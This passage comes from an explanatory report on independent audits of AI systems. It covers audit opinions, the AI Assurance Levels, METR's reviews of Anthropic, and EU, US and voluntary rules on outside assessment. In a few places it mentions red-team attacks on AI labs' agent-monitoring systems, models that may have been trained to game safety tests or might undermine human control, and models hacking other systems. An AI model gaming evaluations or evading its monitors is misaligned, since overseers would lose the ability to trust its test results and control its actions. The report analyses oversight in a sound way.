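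Reasonable assurance still leaves some uncertainty. If the auditor accepts up to five errors in 2,100 decisions, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit of five per thousand will pass about one time in twenty.

### Four kinds of opinion

Under international standards for financial audits, an unqualified opinion means that the audited claim holds in every material respect. A qualified opinion means that it holds except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means that the problems are so serious and widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, and thinks there could be undetected problems on that scale, declines to conclude and issues a disclaimer of opinion. People outside accounting often misread "qualified" as praise and "unqualified" as criticism.

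The March results warrant a qualified opinion because the agent met its limits except on photographs. If most customers sent photographs, the same failure would justify an adverse opinion. If the retailer had lost three weeks of logs, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent. But under those standards, when managers withhold evidence, the auditor qualifies the opinion, disclaims one or resigns, and does not presume that the missing evidence is unfavorable. A harsher rule has some appeal for AI because a developer with something to hide may prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion. Even so, readers need to know whether the auditor found failures or had no chance to look for them.

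METR words its conclusions differently, though some resemble these opinions. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing. This resembles an adverse opinion on Anthropic's argument. It does not imply that the risk was high, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is weak.

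### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier developers, whose auditors may have to consider whether the company is lying. Each of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes the auditors' access from the levels below it. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Could the auditor detect deception? | Readiness |
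|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements; some internal information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, limited red teaming, document review, some interviews | No. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value | Achievable, with early pilots done |
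| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, matching tested models to live ones, comparing policy with practice | Some selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, research on models' internal workings | Most of it | Possibly early 2027 |
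| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; full access for several separate teams; inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers | Yes, apart from entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" because the United States and China, for example, might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

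### Progress since January 2026

AAL-1 work has become fairly routine. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on 1 September, METR (2026) had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an employee interview. This fits the description of AAL-1 well, including the heavy reliance on the company's own statements.

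Auditors have also done much of what AAL-2 requires, but in separate projects. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

The longest engagement led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That meets AAL-2's requirement for duration and much of its requirement for internal information. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received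 access to try the unreleased models itself. METR also investigated the speed of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

AAL-3 still looks distant. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors, and METR took no payment from Anthropic. METR has also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money may not be the main obstacle. But an AAL-3 auditor has authority to examine any system or decision, whereas Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. OpenAI likewise decides what its assessors may see. No AAL-3 audit can begin in early 2027 unless a developer first gives up the right to limit what auditors examine.

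### Confidence and effort

A level of assurance is supposed to express the auditor's confidence, but Brundage and colleagues' levels differ mostly in effort, such as the length of the work and the depth of access. Effort usually increases confidence, but the two don't always match. A tester might need only an afternoon to refute the claim that no message can make the refund agent pay a forbidden refund. Even after years of white-box access, an auditor might still be unsure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra points out that no settled method exists for measuring this, and that training may simply have taught models to game the tests that companies report.

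The framework is more informative about what an auditor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues list the errors that each level cannot detect, so a reader of an AAL-2 report knows that the auditor probably could not have found a well-hidden training run. The reader still does not know how likely each conclusion is to be right. Auditors would do better to report the AAL together with their confidence in each finding. Otherwise a company could get a high level by paying for months of work on a question that nobody yet knows how to answer.

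### A model conclusion for the refund agent

The AALs are meant for frontier developers, so the retailer's auditors would do better to use the accountants' terms. Their conclusion might read:

> In the auditors' opinion, the retailer's refund agent met its reliability limits from 1 to 31 March, except on requests with photographs of receipts. The auditors give reasonable assurance on this conclusion. It covers version 3.2 of the agent, which the retailer ran unchanged all month with a payment limit of €200. The auditors confirmed that the instructions and payment program they examined matched the live ones, but relied on the developer's version label for the language model. The retailer set the limits at five wrong decisions per thousand requests overall and ten per thousand for each listed type of difficult request. A decision is wrong if at least two of three trained reviewers, each applying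 the corrected refund policy independently, would have decided differently. The auditors drew the samples and compared the agent's logs with bank and complaint records. Reviewers found 4 wrong decisions in a random sample of 2,100 requests, 1 in 500 requests with many spelling mistakes, none in 500 that mixed two languages, and 12 in 500 with photographs of receipts. The auditors did not test the agent's resistance to fraud, its protection of customers' addresses or the developer's security. This conclusion expires on 30 September, or earlier if the retailer changes the model, instructions, tools, refund policy or payment limit, begins selling in another country, or finds at least four wrong decisions in any ten days of its routine checks.

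The retailer might prefer to announce that its agent "passed an independent audit". That statement omits the one failure the auditors found, so a customer with only a photograph of a receipt would have no reason to ask for a human. An insurer might assume that the auditors had tested for fraud. Readers also would not know that the retailer set its own limits, or which version the auditors examined.

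### When a conclusion expires

If the retailer raises the payment limit to €1,000 in April, the full conclusion expires that day. The announcement that the agent "passed" has no such condition, and the retailer could leave it on its website for years. The fixed date in September is also necessary because some changes happen without the retailer noticing, such as customers beginning to use the agent differently.

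Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine a new model when the company releases it, and monitor the live system's configuration continuously. The company has little reason to announce that a favourable conclusion has expired, so the auditor could keep a public list of the conclusions that are still valid.

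A conclusion can go out of date before publication. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on 23 September. One was that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results can be verified. By November, METR had already published its longer assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information. It clearly dated the older observations and directed readers to the newer work.

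### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

AI developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, new dangers could appear faster than companies and governments can respond. METR therefore tried to establish how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were likely improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

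The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The public figures alone are good evidence that progress has accelerated, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

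METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave this little weight, since an employee who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

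METR's examination of Anthropic was one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI company so far, yet the top of METR's range was more than twice the bottom. More access would not necessarily have narrowed the range much, because Anthropic's own researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### METR's review of the August risk report

METR compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors at the time.

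Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the acceleration might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

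The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, but it may well be material. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and people needed to know how close the company was to it in order to decide how worried to be. The public wording left out the company's doubts, which readers didn't learn of until November, though Anthropic could fairly reply that its best guess was below two.

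METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This is close to what accountants call a qualified opinion, because METR accepted the main conclusion but objected to an important part of the report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a firmer judgement from Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

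### What Anthropic withheld

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. According to Mowshowitz, the omitted material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published this explanation without endorsing it, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

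The table cannot replace the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert reading it might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic has accepted METR's main findings and acknowledged the drawback of the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, made the same concession in a letter of 4 December to a British House of Commons committee. The committee had asked for the full report, but White refused to provide it or the omitted information, calling the decision a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

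The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that Anthropic might have grounds to keep the material from the public but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This distinction is reasonable, because publishing a training method would help competitors, but showing it to a few legislators under strict conditions need not. However, legislators may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, and any leak would be hard to undo. Anthropic could also let a second group of evaluators read the same material and report whether they agree with METR.

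Readers may also be unable to check a conclusion even if a company says it "redacted nothing", because the report may only summarise some of the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that it only summarised.

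### Correcting mistakes before publication

Auditors make mistakes, and the auditee is often the first to notice them. Suppose the auditors count an agent's refusal of a refund as wrong because they believe the customer asked on day 14. The retailer then produces a delivery record showing that the parcel arrived two days earlier than they thought, so the customer asked on day 16. The agent was right to refuse, and the auditors should correct their count. But if the retailer asks them to replace "did not meet the limit" with "came close to the limit", they should refuse, because it is asking for a more favorable conclusion.

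Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Outsiders can judge whether a company had undue influence only if they know what its input changed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's comments on their October review led to minor changes in wording and an improvement in method. For its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR's approval gives some protection, but it would be safer for the company to send comments and leave the editing to METR.

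A company may also revise a document while an auditor is reviewing it. METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had issued on 11 February, and then a revised version that METR received on 3 March. It published both reviews and documented the differences between them. If METR had published only the second, readers could not have seen which criticisms applied to the original report.

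### What readers think an audit guarantees

The expectations gap between the public and auditors arises partly because some readers expect the impossible, such as proof that a system will never fail. It also arises when auditors fail to meet reasonable expectations, perhaps because the work was careless or the agreed scope was too narrow. Clearer reports can correct unrealistic expectations, but meeting reasonable ones requires better audits.

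For AI, the gap between what people expect audits to detect and what audits can detect is probably widest for deception. Brundage and colleagues state that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels they consider feasible in the near term, are unlikely to detect intentional deception. Yet many people would assume that an auditor who spent months at a company would have noticed if it was lying.

Qualifications also disappear as a conclusion spreads. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's assessment by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted the word "likely", the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz reported the range but called it a confidence interval, which suggests a statistical calculation, whereas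 METR had offered it as a judgement.

Auditors cannot control how others describe their work, but they can write their own short summary and include the most important limitation. For the refund agent, the summary might read, "In March the agent handled typed requests reliably but not photographs of receipts, and nobody tested it against fraud." A journalist could quote that sentence in full, and the retailer could not easily shorten it to "passed" unnoticed.

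## Attaching consequences to audits: laws, agreements and markets

The auditors' qualified opinion on the refund agent has no effect if the retailer ignores the report. An audit becomes a tool of governance when the company must have one, someone with power over the company receives the result, and a bad result has consequences for the company. The retailer's payment provider could set these conditions by contract. The retailer would have its agent audited every March and send the provider the report within 30 days. If the agent missed a limit, the provider would lower the largest refund it may pay without approval, from €200 to €50, until a new test showed that the retailer had fixed the fault.

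The deterrent effect of a fine depends on its size and on the chance that the fault is detected, which audits can raise. Suppose it would cost the retailer €40,000 to make the agent read photographs of receipts properly, and the fine for wrongly refusing refunds is €200,000. A consumer authority with few inspectors might catch one such retailer in twenty. The expected fine is then 0.05 × €200,000 = €10,000, and a retailer that cares only about money will leave the fault alone. If compulsory audits revealed the fault to the authority 80% of the time, the expected fine would be €160,000 and the repair would be worth making. Without audits, the fine would have to exceed €800,000 to make the repair worthwhile, which a court might reject and a small shop could not pay.

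Very heavy penalties can also encourage cheating. A retailer that would have to close after a failed audit has a strong reason to hide logs or pressure the auditor. A temporary cut in the payment limit gives it less reason to do so.

Legislators and governments have so far chosen very different ways to trigger an outside examination.

| Rule | Does it call for an outside examiner? | Trigger | Timing |
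|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act:** uses such as hiring and lending | No, the provider assesses itself | Sale, or a substantial change | December 2027 |
| **EU AI Act:** biometrics | Yes, unless the provider fully follows the EU's reference standards | Sale, or a substantial change | December 2027 |
| **EU AI Act:** AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Only if the rules for that product do | Sale, or a substantial change | August 2028 |
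| **EU code of practice:** the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, with exceptions | Release of a model | Legal duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| **California SB 53** | No, but developers must disclose what role outsiders played | Release of a model | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | No | None | January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes | Once a year | Law in force from 2027, audits from 2028 |
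| **White House Accord** | Yes, but voluntarily | The company's signature | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets conditions for selling systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For most uses the act lists, including hiring, lending and education, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to tell buyers that the system meets EU rules. This conformity assessment is not an audit, because nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

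Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception on the list. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply European standards that carry a presumption of conformity. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to assess products. Since most of the standards are late, providers of biometric systems may need notified bodies more often than the legislators expected. AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate goes through the assessment those laws require, which for many medical devices already includes a notified body.

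A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, and the body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order a system off the market. The act also sets fines for giving a notified body false or misleading information. These fines are an advantage over most private audits, where a company that lies to its auditor usually risks only a breach of contract.

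Outside assessors can examine products before anyone is harmed, which authorities could not do themselves for every product. Choosing which systems need assessment is a political decision that assessors cannot make. The act's outright bans on practices such as social scoring are also political decisions. The refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so the act requires no assessment of whether it gets refunds right, although the retailer must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the retailer bought a program that ranks job applicants, the act would require the program's provider to assess it.

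General-purpose models have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, as well as testing the models themselves. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

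The second exception is realistic because there are few experienced assessors, but a developer could benefit from searching half-heartedly for one. To discourage this, the code requires the developer to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it considers the information insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The weakness of this arrangement is that the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the act by other means, which need not include an outside evaluation.

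### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that covers, among other things, how far outside evaluators helped assess its risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

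New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar plan. The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Both laws make it risky for a developer to publish a false account of its safety work, but they rely on the developer to supply most of the facts. An official can learn from a framework that the company promised to test whether its model assists cyberattacks, but not whether the tests were any good. Incident reports also leave out incidents that the company failed to notice. The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the main duties apply, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. An audit would raise the chance of discovering a breach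 but would not increase the fine.

Illinois's SB 315, which passed the legislature with broad support, requires annual, independent third-party audits of the safety practices behind frontier models (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and the audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the Californian and New York bills and part of a push for states to build a national framework in the absence of federal rules.

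California's SB 53 allows a developer to forgo outside evaluators if it discloses this, while Illinois law requires large developers to be audited. Because a company can hardly maintain separate safety practices for Illinois, the audits could also improve practices in the rest of the country.

An annual audit suits a company's practices better than its models, since a developer may release several models between audits. The state also needs officials who can understand an auditor's findings and are willing to act on them. Federal legislators might intervene before the first audit. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

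### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

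1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
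4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some after the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

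The order of these dates is awkward. Companies are to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so it can hardly have an audit of them to read. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline.

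The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They may therefore write many of the criteria their own auditors will apply.

The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, which can still be useful. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. A committee of directors who heard such warnings directly could have ordered the managers to act, though a committee can also decide to do nothing. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

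Supporters see the accord as a way to gain oversight without slowing the technology down. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

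Their best argument is probably speed. Congress is at an impasse, and Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028. If the signatories keep to their dates, they will all have auditors within about three months of signing.

Critics doubt that companies can be trusted to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after this year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers can reduce the harm. In June, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed an earlier executive order but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the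 White House Executive Order* (2026)).

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes the more technical criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter requirements, but the objection is correct. METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI already work under very different terms, and the accord gives no reason to prefer either.

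Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside assessors, so the third layer may not change much at those two companies. It could matter more at Nvidia and SpaceX, which were not among the four developers that gave METR access to their internal models earlier this year.

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company repeats it in public. American law forbids companies to deceive customers or mislead investors, so a signatory that falsely announced an independent audit would risk an investigation or a lawsuit. But a company that quietly hired a weak auditor would face little legal risk, because the accord is too vague for anyone to prove a violation.

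The same administration has used much stronger powers against a developer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No private auditor could have taken those models off the market. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice, under a framework that it has not published. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether the government applies the same test to every company. Independent audits against published criteria could supply that information, and officials who answer to the public would still decide whether to stop a release.

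### Insurance

Insurers have a direct interest in good audits because they pay for the failures that auditors miss. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, for example, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, at a time when boiler explosions regularly killed people.

Suppose an insurer covers retailers for refunds that their AI agents pay by mistake. Half of the retailers run careful agents that cause €12,000 of losses a year each, and the other half run careless ones that cause €120,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least the average, €66,000. The careful retailers would pay more than five times their expected losses, so many will go uninsured. The insurer will then cover mostly careless retailers and have to raise the premium towards €120,000.

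An audit can prevent this. If it costs €15,000 and convinces the insurer that an agent is careful, the retailer's total cost falls to about €27,000. Once careful retailers can show audit reports, the insurer can reasonably suspect that retailers without one are careless, and it charges them more until they improve.

A market for such reports is emerging. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that combines standards for AI agents with insurance. The offering pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC's certification of agents, which includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter.

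An insurer can also limit its cover to what the auditors examined. Since the auditors did not test the refund agent's resistance to fraud, an insurer might exclude losses from fraud or charge extra to cover them.

Insurance gives companies less incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If a policy pays at most €10 million, a disaster that does €1 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does €10 million, so the premium gives the company no additional reason to prevent the larger one. Governments can require more cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear reactors must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that insurance. The government still licenses and inspects the reactors, because preventing a meltdown is better than compensating people for it.

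### Procurement and investment

A buyer can make an audit a condition of purchase. The retailer might ask the developer of its language model for a recent independent report, advance notice of updates, and the right to end the contract if an auditor finds a serious fault. The developer can then lose a customer over a bad result, without a fine or a court case.

This only works if the customer matters to the developer. A clothes shop has little influence over a company that serves millions of users, but a government or a large bank has much more. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has for years required providers that want federal agencies as customers to pass a security assessment, typically by an accredited outside assessor. Many private customers also benefit, because the provider usually sells them much the same service.

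Desai wants executives choosing an AI supplier to learn from a report who the assessors were, whether they were competent for the task, and what their work covered and omitted. Few buyers will read so closely, and if most only check that a certificate exists, suppliers will look for the cheapest one. Desai also warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive assurance process. Large buyers can reduce this problem by asking for less assurance when the risk is low, so that the supplier of an email-sorting tool does not have to buy the same audit as the supplier of an agent that moves money.

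Procurement protects the people the buyer cares about. The retailer has a reason to demand an agent that does not overpay, but less reason to demand one that never wrongly refuses, because many disappointed customers give up. Laws have to protect those customers, as well as the victims of cyberattacks carried out with someone else's model, who have no contract.

Investors can also ask for audits before they buy a stake or as a condition of a loan. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue over misleading descriptions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. An outside audit could show investors how well the company controls the failures that might lead to such claims. But shareholders mainly lose money when the company does. If a risky release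 would earn a developer €500 million and cost other people €2 billion that the developer would never have to repay, an accurate audit might even lead some investors to support it.

### Liability

Liability addresses that problem by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball, the claimants allege that the breach violated California's computer-fraud law and that the AI system's autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

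An audit report can matter a great deal in such a case, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent asks what risks it knew or should have known about and whether it took reasonable care. Suppose the auditors tell the retailer in April that its agent gets 24 in every thousand photographed receipts wrong. The retailer does nothing, and in September a group of customers sue over refunds they never received. The retailer can no longer claim that it didn't know about the errors, and the report may be the customers' best evidence.

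The same possibility can discourage companies from having audits. A cautious lawyer might advise the retailer not to look for faults that it does not plan to fix. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois, take away that choice. Another answer is to reward companies that pass. The original version of SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let developers use certification by an approved private body as a defence in certain lawsuits over injuries.

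Such protection is dangerous if the audit was narrow. The refund agent's auditors did not test whether it protects addresses, so their report should not help the retailer if the agent reveals one. A fair rule would protect a company only against claims about risks its auditor examined, and only while the auditor's conclusion was still valid. Even then, the company pays the certifier, but the injured person bears the loss from a mistaken certificate unless the law lets them sue the certifier.

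Lawsuits also come after the harm and can take years. They require a victim who can identify the cause and a defendant who can pay. Audits make it easier to identify the cause, since the auditors may have preserved records that the company would otherwise have deleted. But audits cannot help victims collect more than the company owns.

### Licensed private verification

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) as a more systematic way to combine public authority with private expertise. They developed the idea in a 2023 paper. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time of the first paper and later co-founded Anthropic, which he now helps to run and which the proposal would regulate.

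They start from a dilemma. Governments have the authority to regulate AI but often lack the technical knowledge, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. The industry has the knowledge, but nobody elected it and it has an interest in lenient rules. Under their proposal, the work is divided as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes that it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
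2. Private organisations design ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence to regulate.
3. Every company in the field must choose a licensed private regulator and pay for its services.
4. The government checks whether each private regulator's clients achieve the outcomes, and withdraws the licence if they do not.

A government might allow refund agents at most five wrong refusals per thousand valid requests. One private regulator could require monthly samples, and another could require a human to confirm every refusal. If both kept their clients within the limit, retailers would choose the cheaper or more convenient method, and the private regulators would have a reason to invent better methods.

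Unlike an auditor, a private regulator in this system sets requirements for its clients and can discipline them. Later proposals usually give licensed verification bodies the smaller role of testing companies against public goals and certifying the result. The idea is now one of many for outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the American ones in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

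The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient body. A similar arrangement failed badly in finance. American regulators officially recognised a few credit-rating agencies and let banks and funds rely on their ratings, while the issuers of the securities chose and paid the agencies. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage securities and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent such failures by monitoring outcomes and withdrawing licences. The threat of losing a licence is credible only if the government notices failures early and other licensed bodies can take over the clients.

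For refund agents the government could notice early, because they make thousands of decisions a month and anyone can check a sample. It could do the same for self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles. Rare catastrophes are much harder. Suppose the government decides that each of six frontier developers may run at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. Their private regulators do a poor job, and the true chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. The probability that all six get through ten years without a disaster is still

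0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

The government would therefore, more likely than not, see a clean record for a decade and renew every licence. It would have to judge the private regulators by their methods instead, for example by repeating their tests, reading their safety arguments and investigating near misses. That work would require officials with much of the technical knowledge that the proposal was meant to let governments do without.

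## How audits of AI systems have worked in practice

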